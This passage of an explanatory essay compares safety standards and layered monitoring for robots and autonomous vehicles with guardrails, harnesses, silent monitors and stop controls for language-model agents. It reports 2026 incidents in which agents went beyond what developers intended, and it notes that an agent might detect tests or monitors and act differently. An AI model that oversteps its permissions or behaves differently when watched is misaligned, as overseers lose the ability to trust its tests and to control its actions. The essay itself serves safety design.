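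Two newer documents extend this coverage. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a team could use a separate monitor, a constrained planner or both if it can justify the choice with evidence. All four documents apply well before the final test drive. ISO 26262, for example, places its first hazard analysis in the concept phase. UL 4600 also requires teams to keep the safety case up to date after release.

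Industrial robots fall under the ISO 10218 standard, and personal care robots fall under ISO 13482. Benjumea and colleagues also cite IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. Cutting the power is a common emergency response for a machine bolted to the floor, but it can make a two-legged humanoid fall on someone. A hazard analysis at the concept stage would show that the humanoid needs a controlled way to sit or kneel, which affects its motors and battery as well as its software.

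### Approval before deployment, or recall afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. They don't need federal approval before selling a model, but NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. States can add their own controls, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars.

The European Union requires type approval: a national authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated driving systems, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis, safety management and test results. Many countries outside the EU also use the United Nations system, in which countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals. The United States is not part of this system. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 156 requires manufacturers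 to manage software updates and check whether an update affects an existing approval.

Approval can stop a dangerous design before it reaches the public, but only if someone examines the right situation. At the citation rate in Waymo's first school-bus recall, a 10,000-mile approval drive would have less than a 1% chance of including an incident like those cited. A staged test with a school bus might reveal the problem in an afternoon, but someone has to think of that test, which a hazard analysis helps them do.

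Recall can draw on everything a fleet encounters, including hazards that nobody predicted. It also lets manufacturers release useful improvements without waiting for a regulator. But people on the road bear the risk until someone notices the defect and fixes it. Recall and prior approval can work together, since authorities that approve vehicles can also order recalls. Burton and McDermid similarly want regulators to set conditions for deployment and then keep checking safety as the system and its surroundings change.

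### Documents or safety?

A team could finish its software first and fill in all these tables afterwards, which might satisfy an assessor without changing the vehicle. A company could also cut back its safety plan later, as the lawsuit against Figure AI alleges it did. Even a careful document can create false confidence. Leveson warns that risk calculations that omit design errors and poor management can lead to "dangerous complacency".

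The history of system safety explains why engineers adopted these processes, but it isn't conclusive evidence that they work. Leveson recounts that four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. Each designer had been responsible for one part, so many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. The later Minuteman missile was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. But Minuteman also used solid fuel instead of Atlas's liquid propellants, so a better safety record alone wouldn't show that the programme was responsible.

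Leveson argues that safety also depends on managers' attitudes and on whether information reaches the people who need it. A hazard analysis can't prevent an accident if the analysts have no say over the design or the release date.

An assessor can ask what the analysis changed, rather than relying on the paperwork alone. In the school-bus example, the team should be able to show the "unknown" value in the perception system's messages, the lower speed near buses and the result of a test in which a lorry hides the stop arm. Dated design records would show whether the changes came before the architecture was fixed. If the team can't point to any change, the objection probably holds for that project.

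## Does the same problem arise in software agents built on language models?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into a software agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. The agent works towards a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. It can cause harm even though it doesn't control a physical machine, for example by deleting a database or sending money to the wrong account.

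Developers have added some of the safeguards for these agents late. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond what the developers intended, some of which affected other organisations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do something unwanted, as OpenAI points out, so the company could probably have planned the monitor from the start.

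OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of learning from gradual deployment. David Robinson, a safety lead who quit the company, disagrees with that approach, writing that improving safeguards after release "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A limited internal trial is easier to defend than a public release, because fewer people are exposed to any failures and the developers can still change the design.

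### From text to action

*AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) divides an agent into layers. For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The context assembly gathers the customer's message, the order record and the shop's rules. The model generates text from these. The scaffold, the software that runs the loop, turns this text into a plan and proposes an action, such as refunding $40. The harness controls the agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections, so it determines whether the request reaches the payment service. The result goes back into the context, and the loop starts again.

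| Robot | Language-model agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Context assembly | A customer's message can contain false claims or instructions |
| Decision making and trajectory planner | Model and scaffold | The plan is text, with no fixed list of manoeuvres |
| Feedback controller | No close counterpart | A payment service doesn't need constant small corrections |
| Physical limits of brakes and motors | Permissions and spending limits | Engineers have to create the limits |
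| Safety layer | Harness, supervisory models and other checks | Some checks depend on meaning |

The agent is simpler in one way without a controller, because a $40 refund doesn't drift to $40.30 as a vehicle drifts from its path. But physics limits how much harm a robot can do between two checks. The proof for the switching monitor in the braking example needed only the nominal controller's maximum acceleration. Tool calls have no such natural limit, so with unrestricted access to the payment service, the agent could refund every order in the shop's history before anyone noticed.

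### Supervising each action

Lu and Bengio want the harness to collect evidence from supervisory models, ordinary software checks and independent verifiers before any action with serious consequences. The harness can then allow the action, add controls, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. Requesting a new plan resembles the method in *Synergistic Simplex*, where the safety layer sends the planner the constraint it has violated.

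One possible supervisory model is Bengio's proposed Scientist AI Predictor, which would estimate an action's likely consequences but have no goals of its own. Developers would not reward it for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to manipulate people. Its training data would separate claims from facts. If a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the Predictor would treat the message as the customer's claim and estimate whether it was true.

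The harness would compare the Predictor's estimates with limits people had set. This is similar to a chance constraint in a vehicle's planner, and it fails in the same way if the probabilities are wrong. If the shop allows a 2% risk of fraud and the Predictor estimates 1% when the real risk is 10%, the harness approves a refund that it should have referred to a person.

Lu and Bengio also suggest a silent monitor, because a capable agent might behave differently when it detects one. The monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and report to people by a separate route. They argue for the whole architecture but don't test it, so its reliability and cost remain unknown.

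They also treat the system's boundary as relative. If the shop buys an agent that already has guardrails, the shop can treat the product as one component and put its own checks around it. But if both sets of checks use the same language model, the shop shouldn't count them as independent.

### Safe sets for conversations

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, borrow more directly from robotics. They describe an interaction with a model as

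*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, including the conversation so far and the state of any tools, *a*ₜ is the model's action, and *ξ*ₜ is everything unpredictable, such as the user's next reply. As with a robot, the safety mechanism should keep the state inside a safe set.

A series of replies that are each acceptable can still lead to harm. A mental-health assistant might follow its instructions in each reply but miss signs of risk that build up over several turns, and a filter that judges one reply at a time would miss them too.

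Ramnauth and colleagues also apply the robot's hierarchy of constraints to software agents. A high-level planner can rule out goals or sequences of tasks, a middle layer can limit resources, and a low-level layer can check each action. They observe that developers of language-model systems already use several layers but rarely state what each layer assumes about the others.

In their Grounded Observer framework, one model proposes a reply and an observer model checks it against written constraints. The observer can block the reply, request another or redirect the conversation. The researchers used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools, and they report that its interventions reduced drift into unwanted behaviour. These deployments show that a separate observer can work in real conversations, but they provide little evidence about agents that can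 change files or spend money.

The researchers concede that the framework gives no absolute formal guarantees, because the observer has to estimate the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into checks. Robots face uncertainty too, but engineers can measure a robot's distance error in metres, while no equivalent unit exists for an observer's error in judging a student's mood.

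### Three checks at three times

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Its example is a care-home robot that gets its instructions through a language model. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions and the home's policies, and rejects visits during rest periods. An operational layer checks the current situation and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer checks the robot's movements continuously and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

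Each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumptions, as in the contracts between planners and controllers, except that each guarantee holds only with a stated probability. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

At 99% each, the bound is 97%, and like the delivery robot's combined guarantee, it doesn't require independent failures.

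The paper also gives a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. If each layer fails in 1% of tasks, and always in the same tasks, the formula gives 100% safety when the true figure is 99%. That case is realistic because Bensalem and colleagues warn that several layers may depend on the same language model.

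Shared failures are a bigger problem when safeguards back one another up, as in Lu and Bengio's design, because a single cause can make them all fail.

The strongest part of the argument for three layers is that no check made before the robot sets out can determine whether someone will step into the corridor. Safety therefore needs checks at several times, but not necessarily three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues allow that a single component could contain all three stages, though they say this would hide the boundaries between them. The functional layer also fits a robot better than the refund agent, which has no equations of motion for a control barrier function to use.

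They present a mathematical framework and a worked example, but have not tested a complete system. The results they cite from other researchers are better evidence for a narrower claim, that explicit rules can work well for the behaviour they cover. AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software can enforce on an agent, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions in tests of coding agents. Agent-C followed every rule about the order of actions in retail and airline benchmarks.

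### Limits on money and limits on meaning

The shop can write some of its constraints as precisely as a stopping distance. Suppose refunds must not exceed $500 a day. The margin is

*h* = 500 − refunds paid − refunds pending.

With $450 paid and $100 pending, *h* is −$50, so the agent has already exceeded the limit. A check that counted only completed payments would still show $50 available. This is the same mistake as judging whether a vehicle is safe by its distance from an obstacle, without considering its speed.

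Other constraints depend on judgement.

| Constraint | What the harness can check | What the shop can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than $500 a day | Total paid and pending | The agent never exceeds the limit |
| Check identity before paying | Order of tool calls | Every refund follows a recorded check |
| Read only the current customer's records | Permissions | The agent receives no other records |
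| Refund only genuine complaints | A model's judgement | At best, an estimated error rate |
| Never mislead a customer | A model's judgement | At best, an estimated error rate |

The guarantees in the first three rows hold whatever the model generates, as long as every request passes through the check and the check works. They apply to software as well as robots because they cover every possible command. But they only limit harm, so the agent could still refund $500 a day to people who don't deserve it.

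The last two rows have no obvious margin. "Refund 10%" and "refund 100%" differ by one character but have very different effects, while two messages with no words in common can mean the same thing. A control barrier function would need a measure of distance between meanings, and Bensalem and colleagues say that researchers still lack an adequate one. Safety also depends on context, since an agent can harmlessly send a customer's address to that customer but breaches privacy by sending it to someone else.

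An error rate is also hard to establish. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, the shop would need to run about 30,000 independent test cases without an error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an agent's steps are not independent, because each depends on earlier ones, and that engineers must re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replace the model. The test results would also be misleading if the agent detected the tests and behaved differently.

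An agent can also be harder to constrain because it can take so many different actions. A car's controller has steering, throttle and brakes, whereas an agent with a web browser can fill in almost any form on the internet. The shop can't list every harmful use of a browser, but it can limit the agent to reading the current order, replying to the customer and requesting a refund. The agent may then be able to handle fewer unusual complaints.

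Bensalem and colleagues' method for combining limits works here too. Each layer can set its own numerical limits and forbidden areas, and the strictest limit always applies. If the identity service becomes unreliable, the operational layer could reduce the daily limit from $500 to $100. When the harness refuses a refund, it needs to send the agent the new limit, or the agent may keep requesting refunds that the harness will block.

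### When stopping is enough

Stopping an agent is often easier than stopping a car, which keeps moving after the last command. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent, and a half-finished job can be worse than one that never started. Suppose an agent moves 1,000 customer records and deletes each original before anyone has checked the copy. Stopping it halfway may not recover any data lost in copying. If it keeps every original until all the copies pass a check, it can stop at any point without losing data. The task has to be designed this way, because a monitor can't restore lost records.

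The delay before stopping also matters. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern in training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert is serious, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

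IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a stop control that ends a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to write its own shutdown. An agent that made a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls during those 35 seconds, and about 720 during an hour of alerts and investigation. Alerts are therefore useful for harm that builds up slowly or that people can reverse, but a payment or a deletion needs a check before it happens.

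### A safety case before training

Most of these safeguards act on a finished model, but work on a safety case can begin earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models adopt safety cases, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about such safety cases as nascent.

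On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers make the safety argument earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover training the model to behave as intended, isolating it and monitoring it.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes rules under which another member of staff would write a dissenting report on possible flaws, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior reviewer could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. These rules address some of the organisational pressures that lead robot developers to postpone safety work, because they give people who find a problem a way to stop the project.

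The proposal still takes effect partway through development, because reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, after its developers have made many design choices. The guidelines also exclude deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A model that is safe in an isolated training environment may be unsafe with access to a shop's payments, so the refund agent would need its own safety case.

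OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that new abilities make it hard to match the rigor of those in aviation. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, a problem familiar to developers of autonomous vehicles.

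OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. The company also said frontier training should take place without live internet access. This restriction goes further than a new document because it changes the environment in which the model learns. To complement the safety cases, OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

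InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also stays the same when a developer connects the model to a payment service, so the thresholds would need another way to account for tools and permissions.
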